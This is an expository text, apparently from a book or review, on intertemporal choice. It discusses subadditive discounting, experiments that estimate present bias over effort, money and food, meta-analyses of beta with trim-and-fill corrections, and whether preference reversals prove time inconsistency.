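In Daniel Read's research, people discounted more over 24 months when they considered the interval in parts. *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (Read, 2001) called this subadditive discounting. It would also be explained by people responding too little to the length of a wait.

Suppose someone values $100 in a year at $70 today, but takes off 20 per cent for a six-month wait, whether it begins now or in six months. Discounting the $100 in two six-month steps brings it to $80 and then to $64, which is $6 less than the value they gave for the whole year. A discount function that depends only on the distance from today, such as the beta-delta or hyperbolic function, cannot produce these answers, because its discount factors for the two six-month periods must multiply to its factor for the whole year.

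Read found subadditive discounting in three experiments in which people chose between options. In *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, Read and Roelofsma (2003) found the same tendency when people named matching sums instead. Read and Roelofsma also found weak evidence of increasing patience, but thought that subadditive discounting alone might explain their results. *Discounting by intervals*, a later paper by Scholten and Read, presents a model in which the discount rate can depend both on how far away the outcomes are and on how far apart they are.

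Subadditive discounting can look like present bias if a researcher asks only about waits that begin today. For example, a person might discount a reward by 10 per cent for any wait of a month and by 30 per cent for any wait of a year. They treat a month that starts today like one that starts next year, so they show no static reversal. But fitting the beta-delta formula to their discounts for a month's wait and a year's wait from today gives a monthly δ of 0.977 and a β of 0.92.

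Enke and colleagues found subadditive discounting in both of their tasks. When payments were delayed, annual discounting was about 8 percentage points lower over a whole interval than over its two halves. The difference was about 10 points when payments were shrunk but not delayed, so people can discount subadditively without any waiting. Participants who were sure of their answers showed almost no subadditivity with the vouchers, but still showed a difference of about 4 points with hypothetical money.

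### Which designs the explanations reach

Errors in handling the length of a wait matter most for studies that compare short and long waits from today, as Thaler's survey did. They matter less if the experimenter moves both dates and keeps the gap between them fixed, because the calculation is about equally hard each time. Enke and colleagues checked this by postponing both payments by four or six months. Annual discounting fell by three to four percentage points in each of their three main experiments with delays. In the task without delay, the equivalent change raised it by almost four points. With delays, the fall was no larger among people who doubted their answers than among people who were sure. Error therefore does not explain the fall and may have hidden part of it.

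But the remaining present bias is small. If annual discounting fell from 40 to 36 per cent, for example, the implied β for a six-month gap would be about 0.97, whereas fitting the formula to all the answers in the main delay task gave 0.77.

The Nairobi experiment also held the gap fixed, so difficulty with long waits probably doesn't explain its β of about 0.9. Difficult calculation also probably doesn't explain a consistent shift in a revision design, where people face the same calculation in advance and on the day. Someone who misjudges an exchange rate between two days' work will probably misjudge it the same way both times. Random slips can still cause reversals, but these should go in both directions unless most people had planned to wait and so could slip only towards the present.

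Enke and colleagues have also become more specific about what their evidence covers. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, attributed hyperbolic discounting in general to mistakes. The published version, *Complexity and Time* (2025), refers to discount rates measured over money. Enke and colleagues think the same errors may affect choices about consumption, but say testing this will require new kinds of experiments.

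The certainty explanation is harder to rule out in revision designs. A person planning next week's work is unsure what either workday will be like. When the first day arrives, that day's effort is certain but the later effort is not, because the person might fall ill or drop out before then. If people dislike a certain cost more than a likely one, they will postpone work just as a present-biased person would. Reliable payment does not remove this uncertainty. An experimenter would have to vary the odds of doing the work independently of its timing, but Reddinger varied only the odds that a whole schedule would take effect.

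## Scheduling unpleasant work: effort experiments and the pooled estimates of beta

The objection that choices over money reveal interest rates rather than tastes predates the experiments. As Ericson and Laibson (2018) recall in *Intertemporal Choice*, Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1928 that someone who can borrow and lend at a rate r must discount money at r, whatever their discount rate for utility.

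To avoid this problem, some researchers ask people to schedule tedious work instead of payments. Tedious work is a kind of negative consumption because it takes away leisure, and people feel the tedium while they are working. They cannot save or borrow work as they can money. Some substitution is still possible, but much less than with cash. For example, a student with a lot of experimental work on Wednesday might put off the laundry that day.

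Present bias should make people want money sooner but work later.

### Seven weeks of Greek letters and Tetris

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger recruited 102 students for a seven-week study at the University of California, Berkeley. They reported it in a 2013 working paper, *Working Over Time*, and published it in 2015 with the same main conclusions. The figures here come from the working paper.

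The students did two jobs. In the first, each task was to copy a row of 35 slightly blurry Greek letters by clicking on an on-screen keyboard, with at least 80 per cent accuracy. In the second, each task was to complete four rows of Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling blocks together. A task of either kind took about 55 seconds at first and 46 seconds by the end.

In week 1, each student came to the laboratory and divided tasks between week 2 and week 3. In week 2, they logged in remotely and divided the same work again, without seeing their earlier answers. They knew from the start that they would choose twice. The computer then picked one of their 20 choices at random, with a 90 per cent chance that it came from week 2, and they had to do the work as that choice divided it. The students repeated the procedure in weeks 4, 5 and 6, with an offer of commitment added.

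Students who completed everything received $100 in week 7, and those who did not received $10. The payment was the same however they divided the work, so doubts about being paid could not favor one week over the other. Every week, students also had to do ten tasks of each kind before making any choices, so they had to log in on both dates whatever they chose, and they had always done the same amount of work just before deciding.

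The exchange rate between the weeks varied. If eₜ is the number of tasks in the sooner week and eₜ₊ₖ the number in the later one, students had to satisfy

eₜ + R eₜ₊ₖ = 50,

where the task rate R was 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5. At a rate of 0.5, a student could do 50 tasks in week 2 or 100 in week 3. At 1.5, the choice was between 50 and about 33.

Ninety students finished the study, but a computer error lost one student's first answers. Another nine made choices that did not change with the task rate in at least one week, which makes their parameters almost impossible to estimate. The main analysis covers the remaining 80, and adding the nine back hardly changes the results. All the students had been willing to wait seven weeks for most of their pay, so they may have been more patient than other students.

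### From a division of tasks to an estimate of β

Augenblick and colleagues assumed that the discomfort of doing e tasks in a day is (e + 10)ᵞ, where the 10 stands for the compulsory tasks. If γ (gamma) is above 1, each extra task is more unpleasant than the one before. The total discomfort that a student wants to minimise is

(eₜ + 10)ᵞ + βδᵏ(eₜ₊ₖ + 10)ᵞ,

where k is seven days and β appears only if the student is choosing in the sooner week itself.

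One more task in the sooner week adds γ(eₜ + 10)ᵞ⁻¹ to the discomfort. It also removes 1/R tasks from the later week, each of which counts for βδᵏγ(eₜ₊ₖ + 10)ᵞ⁻¹. At the best division these two effects are equal:

(eₜ + 10)ᵞ⁻¹ = βδᵏ(eₜ₊ₖ + 10)ᵞ⁻¹/R.

Taking logarithms gives the equation that Augenblick and colleagues estimated:

ln[(eₜ + 10)/(eₜ₊ₖ + 10)] = [ln β + k ln δ − ln R]/(γ − 1).

This equation has the same form as the one for money, but its divisor, γ − 1, is positive, while the divisor for money, α − 1, is negative. A β below 1 therefore reduces the sooner amount instead of raising it. Students' responses to the task rate identify γ, the change in their answers between week 1 and week 2 identifies β, and how they divided the work in week 1 identifies δ. Since every gap was seven days, the experiment provides little evidence about how they would discount over other intervals.

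Suppose γ is 1.589, β is 0.888, δ is 1 and the task rate is 1. In week 1 the student plans 25 tasks for each of weeks 2 and 3. In week 2 the student wants to do about 21.5 tasks now and 28.5 next week. If γ were only 1.2, the same β would cut the week 2 work to about 15 tasks. An estimate of β therefore depends on correctly estimating γ, which describes how discomfort grows with the number of tasks, and this is why the experiment needed several task rates.

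### Less work on the day, but little change for money

The students assigned an average of 26.59 tasks to week 2 when they chose in advance and 24.12 when they chose again in week 2, a fall of 9.3 per cent (p < 0.01). The average fell at every task rate. The estimated β was 0.900 for the Greek letters, 0.877 for Tetris and 0.888 (standard error 0.033) for the two together. The estimated δ was almost exactly 1.

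These figures cover only the first round, weeks 1 to 3, which Augenblick and colleagues used to see whether it predicted who would accept commitment in the second. Over both rounds, the average fall was 1.59 tasks, which implies a fall of only about 0.7 in the second round. Perhaps students had learned to plan for what they would want, or were used to the work. A stable β would not predict such a large decline between rounds unless something else changed.

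In weeks 1 and 4, the students also divided $20 between payments three or six weeks apart, and they received at least $5 more on each date. Any money due that day was paid in cash before they left the laboratory. The 75 students with complete answers took $0.54 more on the sooner date when that date was today (p = 0.09). The estimate of β for money was 0.974 across all the choices and 0.988 for the three-week gaps alone. The first is significantly below 1, but both are significantly closer to 1 than the estimate for work.

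The Berkeley result counts against the idea that a few hours' delay hid present bias in San Diego, because the Berkeley students could get cash immediately and still showed only slight present bias for money. In 86 per cent of their money choices, they took all the money at one date, as people comparing interest rates would. Their utility was also nearly linear, which should have made present bias easy to see. With the average δ and a β of 0.9, a student offered an extra 11 per cent for waiting three weeks would have taken nearly all the money at the sooner date if that date was today, but would have waited if both dates were in the future. The participants in Nairobi, who did show present bias for immediate payments, divided their money between dates much more often. The bias may therefore appear only when payments are immediate and people also treat them as something to spend.

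Estimates for individual students were more spread out for work than for money:

| | Work | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Average of individual β | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Students with present bias (β below 0.99) | 56% | 33% |
| Students with future bias | 29% | 17% |

Students' β for work was almost uncorrelated with their β for money (−0.05), though random error in each student's estimates would weaken any true correlation. When Augenblick and colleagues added the second round of work choices, students with present bias for money were somewhat more likely to have it for work (a correlation of 0.24, p = 0.03).

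### An offer of commitment

In week 4, students could commit to their advance choices by making them more likely to count. Normally an advance choice had a 10 per cent chance of counting and a choice made on the day had a 90 per cent chance. Commitment swapped these chances. Students chose between the two arrangements 15 times, with a bonus of up to $10 for choosing one or the other, and the computer carried out one of these decisions.

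When neither arrangement carried a bonus, 47 of the 80 students (59 per cent) chose commitment. When one carried a $0.25 bonus, nearly everyone chose it, with 91 per cent refusing commitment if the bonus was for refusing and 90 per cent accepting if it was for accepting.

If all 80 students had been indifferent and chosen at random, a split at least as uneven as 47 to 33 would occur about one time in seven. The 59 per cent share choosing commitment is therefore weak evidence of demand for it. The earlier behaviour of the students who chose commitment is better evidence. In week 2 they had cut 3.58 tasks from the work they had planned for that day, compared with 0.89 for the others. Their estimated β was 0.835, against 0.965 for those who preferred flexibility (p = 0.03 for the difference). The model predicts this difference if at least some present-biased people know about their bias.

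A student's estimated β in the first round predicted whether they chose commitment, but a yes-or-no classification of present bias did not. Present bias for money was not a significant predictor either.

In week 5, students who had accepted the commitment still wanted to do less that day than they had planned, by about 3 per cent of the budget, so it made many of them do work they would have preferred to postpone. But the 3.58 tasks came to only about three minutes of copying or Tetris, and even a student who knew exactly how present-biased they were might not have paid $0.25 to move that work from one week to another.

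### Other reasons to postpone

Few students logged in so late at night that they might have postponed work for lack of time. Augenblick and colleagues found that students chose, on average, about eight hours before the midnight deadline for logging in, and only eight of the 80 ever chose with less than two hours left.

The drop in work is also unlikely to have come from students finding the tasks harder than they expected. If the discomfort had begun to rise more or less steeply with each task, their response to the task rate should have changed, with more work in week 2 at some rates and less at others, but the average fell at every rate. Uncertainty about how unpleasant the work would be is an unlikely explanation too, because it usually pushed the estimated β up in simulations by Augenblick and colleagues. People who fear a very bad day tend to plan less work for it, and on most days they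 find they can do more.

Simple mistakes would not explain why the changes mostly went one way, or why some students repeated them. Students who had postponed work in a particular choice in the first round were 58 per cent more likely than others to postpone it in the matching choice in the second, although the sizes of the changes in the two rounds were not significantly correlated. A change in students' taste for the work between the two choices is harder to rule out, and experiments with food show this possibility more clearly. Augenblick and colleagues reply that people whose tastes may change should want flexibility, yet the students who postponed most were the ones who chose commitment.

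### Paying people by the job

In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) let people choose how much to work rather than when. Participants from Prolific typed strings of characters on three consecutive days for 1 to 9 pence a job. The first job took one typing task and each later job took one more than the job before, so five jobs required 15 tasks and 13 jobs required 91. On Day 1, participants chose how many jobs to do on each of the three days. They chose again on Day 2 for Days 2 and 3, and on Day 3 for that day.

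All the money arrived on Day 3, which let Cerrone and colleagues estimate separate βs for work and money. Effort is immediate only in choices about the same day's work, and pay is immediate only in choices made on Day 3. If one β applied to both, someone who decided on Day 2 how much to work on Day 3 would have no reason to change their mind when Day 3 came, because the effort and the pay would both become immediate then.

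Participants chose 4.17 fewer tasks, or about 14 per cent fewer, for the same day than for a future day. The estimates of β for work ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the statistical method. For money they ranged from 0.95 to 1.09, and none differed significantly from 1. About as many individuals were future-biased as present-biased for money.

The result for work supports the Berkeley experiment's finding with a different population and a different kind of choice. The result for money is less informative, because participants earned only about 35 pence a day from the typing and the Day 3 payments came in the evening, after everyone had finished. If people treat pay that is a few hours away as future pay, β would have applied to the pay in every choice. Participants also predicted how much they would later choose to work, which provides evidence on whether they foresee their bias.

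### Hours or days

Most experiments compare today with a date at least a day away, so they cannot determine when the present ends. Ned Augenblick, one of the three researchers behind the Berkeley study, designed another experiment to find out. Under his registered plan, *Short-term discounting in real-effort task* (Augenblick, 2016), participants would practise a task for a week and then, over the next three weeks, receive questions by text message about how much of it they would do at various wages. Someone due to work on Friday afternoon might get the same questions on Monday morning, Wednesday afternoon and Thursday afternoon. Ninety-nine people took part.

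If the present lasts an hour and δ is close to 1, the beta-delta model predicts nearly identical answers on all three days, followed by a sudden drop when the work is about to begin. A hyperbolic discounter's answers would fall a little each time. According to Imai and colleagues, Augenblick (2018) found that a delay of only a few hours substantially reduced present bias.

This agrees with what Balakrishnan and colleagues found for payments in Nairobi. Results for two different rewards therefore suggest that the present lasts for hours, not days. The Malawi results are an exception, because revisions there were larger within six days of the payment. A bias that fades over a few hours, rather than disappearing at a single moment, fits the beta-delta model well enough for comparisons between today and next week, but less well for comparisons within a single day.

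A short present would also affect the Berkeley estimate. Students there could choose in the morning and had until two the next morning to finish the work. Those who chose hours before working may have regarded the day's tasks as in the future, in which case the estimate of 0.888 would understate their bias against immediate work. Students who chose later in the day showed more present bias, but Augenblick and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and people who tend to put things off may also log in later.

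### People who finish early

The experiments at Berkeley and on Prolific let people divide work or choose how much to do. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's best-known examples, such as the report due within four Saturdays, a person must instead choose which day to do a single task. Someone with β below 1 should tend to put such a task off.

Freeman and Laughren (2024), in *Task completion without commitment*, created this situation for 82 participants at Simon Fraser University, using a task based on the Berkeley one. Each chore was to copy 40 Greek letters without a mistake, which typically took 75 seconds. The experiment ran from Monday to Thursday. Participants considered many schedules, such as 22 chores on Monday, 20 on Tuesday or 18 on Wednesday, and for each one chose to work "today" or "not today". One schedule, which the computer had picked at the start, determined what they had to do. Those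 who met all the requirements received 25 Canadian dollars the following Sunday, whichever day they had worked.

Someone who finished on Monday made no further choices, so people eager to finish could drop out of the later data. Freeman and Laughren therefore based their main estimates on 52 participants whose schedule did not let them finish on Monday. For some of the schedules with only two dates, the table gives the share who chose the first available day over the later one.

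| Chores on the first, second and third day | First day over second | First day over third |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 20, 28 | 96% | 88% |
| 20, 20, 20 | 77% | 77% |
| 22, 20, 18 | 57% | 50% |
| 25, 20, 16 | 46% | 43% |

When the number of chores was the same every day, more than three-quarters of people chose to work immediately. Even when waiting would have reduced the work, participants chose the first of the two available days 52 per cent of the time. Nearly half did 25 chores rather than wait a day and do 20, which added about six minutes of work.

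If discomfort is proportional to the number of chores, a beta-delta discounter works today only when today's chores are fewer than βδᵏ times the number required k days later. With a β of 0.888 and a δ of 1, tomorrow's 20 chores would count as 17.8, so the person would refuse to do even 18 today. Freeman and Laughren estimated a β of 1.54 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.96) and a daily δ of 0.93, which together imply that a chore tomorrow feels 1.43 times as bad as one today.

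Allowing β to exceed 1 does not make the model fit these results. People copying Greek letters appeared present-biased at Berkeley, where they could split the work between two days, and future-biased at Simon Fraser, where they could not. If β describes a person's attitude to immediate discomfort, it should not depend so heavily on whether the work can be split. Casari and Dragone's students in Bologna also faced a single task, and two-thirds of them wanted to hear the unpleasant noise at once.

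Freeman and Laughren also looked for choices that contradicted each other from one day to the next, and found none for 50 of the 82 participants. The test was easy to pass for 29 of those 50, because they always chose to work on Monday when they could and so never revealed on Monday whether they would rather work on Tuesday or Wednesday.

Participants may have dreaded the work, but according to Freeman and Laughren, dread strong enough to explain these choices would also have made the Berkeley students move work to the sooner date. The trouble of logging in cannot explain the choices, because everyone had to log in and do one chore on each of the four days. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, since everyone received a reminder each morning.

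Freeman and Laughren suggest two other possibilities. People may have an urge to get tasks started, or they may feel a fixed cost from having anything left to wait for, good or bad. Benhabib and colleagues proposed a similar cost for delayed money, where it makes people take the earlier payment. With a chore, it would make people do the work now. This cost could also help reconcile the results of the two experiments that used Greek letters. The Berkeley students had compulsory work in both weeks, so they couldn't finish the job early by working harder in week 2. The cost would then not have affected how they divided the rest of the work, and their choices could have reflected β without it.

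Caution may also have contributed. Participants who put the work off and then had a busy Wednesday stood to lose the whole $25, and finishing early reduced that risk. Procrastinators could also have dropped out, but only seven of the 89 people who started did not finish, too few to reverse the result.

### Averaging across studies

Estimates of β range from about 0.3 in Reddinger's experiment to above 1.5. Imai and colleagues collected 220 estimates from 28 articles, all of which used convex time budgets, and found that people were present-biased on average. Many individual estimates did not differ significantly from 1, but most of those that did were below it. The kind of reward explained more of the variation than any other factor, with a larger bias for work than for money. The evidence on work was limited, however, because only eight of the 36 studies in their collection that estimated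 β used effort.

*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covered 86 studies and included every method of measurement. The average β was 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. If utility is linear, a β of 0.938 means that a person wants about $6.60 extra to accept any delay at all in receiving $100. On average, present bias was stronger for work than for money, but weaker for work than for rewards such as food.

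An earlier draft, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), explains how they calculated such averages. They gave each estimate a weight of

1/(s² + h²),

where s is the estimate's standard error and h measures how much the true β differs between studies. Suppose one study has a standard error of 0.02 and another 0.2. If h were zero, the precise study would have 100 times the weight of the other. With h at 0.1, it has about five times the weight. The more the studies truly differ, the less sense it makes to let a few large ones determine the answer.

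### Correcting for selective reporting

An average can mislead if researchers are more likely to report some results than others. Suppose the true β is 1 and many small studies measure it imprecisely. Some will find 0.7 and others 1.3. If researchers report the 0.7 as present bias but attribute the 1.3 to a faulty experiment and leave it out, the average of the reported results will be below 1, even if no one fabricated data.

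A funnel plot can reveal selective reporting by showing each estimate of beta against its precision, with precise estimates at the top and imprecise ones at the bottom. If researchers report everything, the points form an upside-down funnel, because imprecise estimates scatter widely but evenly on both sides. A gap at the bottom right, where imprecise estimates above 1 should be, suggests that some results are missing. Imai and colleagues found modest signs of selective reporting in this direction, and the difference between money and other rewards shrank when they corrected for it.

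In their 2021 draft, Cheung and colleagues made the correction with a method called trim-and-fill. The analyst removes the most extreme estimates from the crowded side until the plot is symmetrical, and finds the centre of the remaining estimates. The analyst then puts the removed estimates back, adds a mirror image of each on the other side of the centre, and recalculates the average. If the centre is 0.9, a removed estimate of 0.5 gets a mirror image at 1.3.

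| Analysis | Reward | Average β | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft, uncorrected | Money | 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| 2021 draft, corrected for selective reporting | Money | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| 2025 version, corrected for selective reporting | Money | 0.938 | 0.905 to 0.972 |
| 2021 draft, uncorrected | Other rewards | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.85 |
| 2025 version | Other rewards | 0.750 | 0.643 to 0.857 |

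The draft's 0.82 and 0.87 for money therefore come from the same studies, before and after the correction. A separate correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results, gave 0.84. The later figure of 0.938 comes from a larger collection of studies. The draft covered 62 papers from a search in December 2018, and the estimates for money in them rose towards 1 over the years, so newer studies probably explain part of the increase.

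Trim-and-fill works only if missing results make the plot lopsided. Suppose small field studies, which tend to be imprecise, also tend to recruit people who are more present-biased than students. The plot would then be lopsided even if researchers had reported everything, and the correction would remove a real difference. For rewards other than money, Cheung and colleagues found no evidence of selective reporting in the 2025 version. This is mildly reassuring, but the draft had only 13 such estimates, too few to detect missing results easily.

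### What the averages hide

The confidence interval around 0.938 describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of β among people. The average would be 0.938 if everyone had that β, but also if three-quarters of people had no bias and the rest had a β of about 0.75. In the first case everyone would be slightly impatient, while in the second a minority would often abandon their plans. In the 2021 draft, the median estimate for money was 0.96, well above the mean of 0.86, because a few studies reported very low values. About 57 per cent of the estimates showed significant present bias, 36 per cent showed no significant bias and 7 per cent showed future bias.

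Some of the variation is related to who was studied and how they were paid. In the draft, Cheung and colleagues found stronger present bias among adults in general than among university students, and in Europe than in North America. It was also stronger in studies that paid by bank transfer than in those that paid cash, the opposite of what we would expect if only immediate money triggered the bias. Whether the rewards were real or hypothetical made no significant difference. Convex time budgets gave estimates closer to 1 than price lists did, but this difference was no longer significant after controlling for other features of the studies.

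The studies also do not all measure the same thing, since "now" may mean cash in hand, a cheque that evening or work at some point before midnight. Averaging the Berkeley estimate for work with Freeman and Laughren's would give about 1.2, which suggests a mild future bias that describes neither group.

Pooling also does not remove errors that many studies share, such as the calculation mistakes that Enke and colleagues found. The set of pooled studies depends on which researchers calculated β. For the 2021 draft, Cheung and colleagues found 42 papers that did not report β but whose data would have allowed an estimate. They wrote to the researchers and received data for three of the papers.

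## Food chosen in advance and the problem of changing tastes

Students who postponed copying Greek letters may simply have felt differently about the task when the day came. Appetite changes more than dislike of tedious work does, so changing tastes are a bigger problem for experiments with food.

In these experiments, a person usually chooses between two foods that arrive at the same time. The beta-delta model can still predict a reversal, because the foods' benefits arrive at different times. In an example from *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998), the healthy option brings 25 units of utility in the period it is eaten and 200 in the next, while the unhealthy one brings 100 in each. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, someone choosing what to eat now values the healthy option at 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one at 100 + 50 = 150, and chooses the unhealthy one. If both foods are a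 period away, β applies to all of the utility, so the values are 112.5 and 100 and the person plans to eat the healthy one.

### Free snacks in Amsterdam

Read and van Leeuwen offered a free snack to 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. Each person chose from apples, bananas, Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps and coated nuts, for delivery a week later at a stated time of day. When the experimenters came back, they asked each person what they wanted right now and handed it over. The experimenters did not mention the earlier choice, and told anyone who felt bound by it that they could have any snack.

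About half the employees had planned to have fruit, but fewer than a fifth took it on the day. To vary hunger, the experimenters visited either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, with 50 people in each combination of times.

| Time of advance choice | Time of delivery | Planned fruit | Of these, switched to an unhealthy snack | Of the rest, switched to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late afternoon | Late afternoon | 11 of 50 | 82% | 5% |
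| After lunch | Late afternoon | 23 of 50 | 82% | 7% |
| Late afternoon | After lunch | 28 of 50 | 69% | 0% |
| After lunch | After lunch | 37 of 50 | 62% | 8% |

People who were hungry when they planned ordered less fruit, even when the delivery time was the same. They seem to have assumed that they would feel roughly the same in a week. This kind of mistake can cause a reversal without present bias, since someone who has just had lunch may underestimate how much they will want chocolate at five o'clock.

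But this mistake cannot explain most of the reversals here. People in the first and last groups were about equally hungry on both occasions, yet most of those who had planned to have fruit abandoned it. People in the third group planned when hungry and ate when full, so the mistake should have made them switch towards fruit, but none of the 22 who had ordered an unhealthy snack did.

### Groceries in Chicago and Los Angeles

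In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) studied 389 customers of two grocery shops in poor neighbourhoods, 218 in Chicago and 171 in Los Angeles. The customers signed up for free home deliveries and did not know they were in an experiment. Each filled a $10 basket from 20 foods that cost $1 each, half of them fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. A week later, the delivery person brought the basket and some extra items, and unexpectedly offered to exchange up to four foods.

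At this first delivery, 38 per cent of customers exchanged something. Some customers in Los Angeles received a second surprise offer the following week, and altogether 46 per cent made an exchange at one delivery or the other. Where the exchanges changed the balance between produce and snacks, 86 per cent reduced the amount of fruit and vegetables.

On average, baskets lost only about 0.2 of a fruit or vegetable item out of ten foods and gained about 60 calories, or 2 per cent. The effect may have been small because customers were choosing food for the next few days. In a survey in Los Angeles, they reported eating most of the foods within three days. If the present lasts only hours, as the experiments in Nairobi and with paid work suggest, much of the food was still for the future when it arrived, and β would have had little effect on the exchanges.

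For a later delivery, customers could commit to their order or keep the option of exchanging items. Commitment was free, and 53 per cent chose it at least once. Customers who had exchanged something at the first delivery were less likely to commit than those who had not. The shares were 22 and 40 per cent in Chicago, and 59 and 90 per cent in Los Angeles. At Berkeley, by contrast, the students who had postponed the most work were the most likely to commit. Sadoff and colleagues conclude that the people with the greatest self-control problems may be the least aware of them.

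Sadoff and colleagues also considered whether changed circumstances caused the exchanges. Fruit might have looked worse on arrival than packaged snacks, so in Los Angeles they used mostly perishable foods of both kinds, and the results were similar. Making exchanges was only weakly correlated with having become very hungry since ordering (0.07) and with having more children present at delivery (0.03). Other changes could have gone unrecorded, but Sadoff and colleagues argue that random shocks should not push choices in a systematic direction.

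### A consistent person who usually switches

Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that random shocks can do that. In the working-paper version, they construct an example that reproduces the Amsterdam result with people who have no present bias.

On the day, a person has an 80 per cent chance of feeling normal, in which case the unhealthy snack is better for them by 1 unit of utility. They have a 20 per cent chance of having overeaten, in which case it is worse by 5. Someone who does not yet know how they will feel compares the averages. The unhealthy snack's expected advantage is

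0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2,

so this person orders fruit. When the day comes, they will want the unhealthy snack four times out of five. Their plan was correct given what they knew, and so is the switch.

To match the figures from Amsterdam, suppose that 37.5 per cent of people don't know in advance how they will feel and the other 62.5 per cent do. Everyone in the first group and a fifth of the second order fruit, which is 50 per cent of all the people. On the day, only 20 per cent want fruit. The 30 per cent who change their minds all switch from fruit to an unhealthy snack.

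People switch mostly from fruit to chocolate because a choice depends on which option is better, not how much better. When planning, a person gives weight to a rare but strong reason for eating fruit. On most days that reason is absent, and a weak preference for chocolate is enough to make the person choose it. Random changes in taste favor neither direction only if the reasons for each food are about equally strong.

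The argument does not depend on the example's assumption, which may seem odd, that most people know a week ahead whether they will have overeaten. Suppose instead that half the population always prefers chocolate and orders it. The other half prefer chocolate by 1 unit on 60 per cent of days and fruit by 2 units on the rest. Fruit is again the better plan for them, so they order it. As before, 50 per cent of the population choose fruit in advance and 20 per cent choose it on the day.

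### When a reversal refutes consistency

Strack and Taubinsky's main theorem concerns single-peaked rankings. A ranking is single-peaked if the options lie along a line, such as the number of tasks to do on Wednesday, and become less attractive the further they are from the person's favourite in either direction. Any ranking of two options is single-peaked.

The theorem assumes the researcher has far more data than any experiment provides, including the exact probability of every ranking the person might have on the day. Even with these data and the person's full advance ranking, the researcher can rule out time consistency only if the person prefers one option to another in advance but is certain to have the opposite preference on the day. If the researcher knows only part of the advance ranking, a cycle of such comparisons among several options would also rule it out.

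To see why certainty matters, suppose someone always orders fruit in advance but takes chocolate on 99 days out of 100. If they prefer chocolate by 1 unit on those days and fruit by more than 99 units on the remaining day, ordering fruit is the right plan. Rankings do not show how strong a preference is, so the researcher cannot rule this out. If the person took chocolate every day, there would be no day when a strong preference for fruit could justify the order.

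With more than two options, the researcher must find strengths of preference that fit every comparison at once. Strack and Taubinsky prove that this is always possible when the rankings are single-peaked, unless the person shows a particular reversal. Assuming that each additional task is more unpleasant than the last helps very little, because it only adds the requirement that the advance ranking be single-peaked too.

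Reversals were far from certain in both food experiments. More than a quarter of the Amsterdam employees who ordered fruit took it, and most customers in Chicago and Los Angeles exchanged nothing at the first delivery. Strack and Taubinsky know of no revision experiment in which the data show that a reversal was certain.

Sadoff and colleagues rejected consistent preferences in a statistical test (p < 0.01). They estimated that customers placed about 25 per cent less value on a food being a fruit or vegetable at delivery than when ordering. But the test assumed that random shocks to the value of each food followed one particular distribution, the same on both occasions. Strack and Taubinsky prove that when every food has some chance of being a customer's favourite on the day, as in this model, consistent preferences can always fit the data if the shocks may take other forms. The test could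 therefore have rejected consistency because preferences are inconsistent or because its assumption about the shocks is wrong.

### One revision and many values of β

Even if people are present-biased, it is difficult to measure by how much. Strack and Taubinsky illustrate this with an example based loosely on the Berkeley experiment. A person plans in advance to do 50 per cent of a job in the first period and the rest in the second. When the first period comes, they choose to do 45 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

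Let x be the share of the job done in the first period. Doing it causes discomfort of θ₁xᵞ then and θ₂(1 − x)ᵞ in the second period, where θ₁ and θ₂ measure how unpleasant the work is in each. They might depend on how tired or busy the person is. With δ at 1, the best division satisfies

(γ − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)] = ln(E[θ₂]/E[θ₁]) + ln β,

where E[θ] is the value the person expects when choosing, and ln β appears only in the first period. In advance the person expects the work to be equally unpleasant in both, which gives the 50 per cent plan. Later they have new information, so both β and a change in E[θ₂]/E[θ₁] can move x away from 50 per cent.

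The usual method assumes that ln(E[θ₂]/E[θ₁]) averages zero after the new information arrives. β then accounts for the whole average shift and is estimated at 0.82 if γ is 2. Strack and Taubinsky derive the results of other assumptions, all of which fit the same data exactly.

| What the person learns when the first period comes | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How unpleasant the work is in both periods, which vary independently and equally | 0.82 | 0.67 |
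| Only how unpleasant it will be in the second period | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Only how unpleasant it is now | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How unpleasant it is now, which predicts an even larger difference in the second period | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| How unpleasant it is now, which predicts a smaller difference in the second period | 0.56 | 0.15 |

These values differ because the shocks are lopsided. Work can be several times as unpleasant as usual on a bad day, but its unpleasantness cannot fall below zero, so a few very bad days raise the average and most days are better than average. If people learn only about the second period, they usually find that it will be easier than expected, so even someone with a β of 1 would usually postpone some work, and present bias accounts for less of the shift. If they learn only about today, it usually turns out easier than expected, so someone with a β of 1 would usually do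 more than planned. People actually do less, which implies a stronger bias.

The last two rows assume that θ₂ changes with θ₁. In the fourth row, a 10 per cent rise in θ₁ predicts a rise of about 15 per cent in θ₂, and in the fifth, a rise of about 5 per cent. If θ₁ and θ₂ changed in almost exactly the same proportion, the estimate of β could be arbitrarily large or arbitrarily close to zero.

The most extreme values require shocks that are hard to believe. The formulas behind the 0.15 and the 8.17 imply that, on a day one standard deviation worse than typical, the work is about seven times as unpleasant as usual. The shocks must be this large to produce the observed spread of choices because they change both periods in the same direction. A curve with γ at 3 is also much steeper than the one at Berkeley, where γ was estimated at 1.589. With that estimate, the same five assumptions give a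 β between about 0.78 and 1.10, and even the two extremes require a bad day to be only 1.8 times as unpleasant as a typical one.

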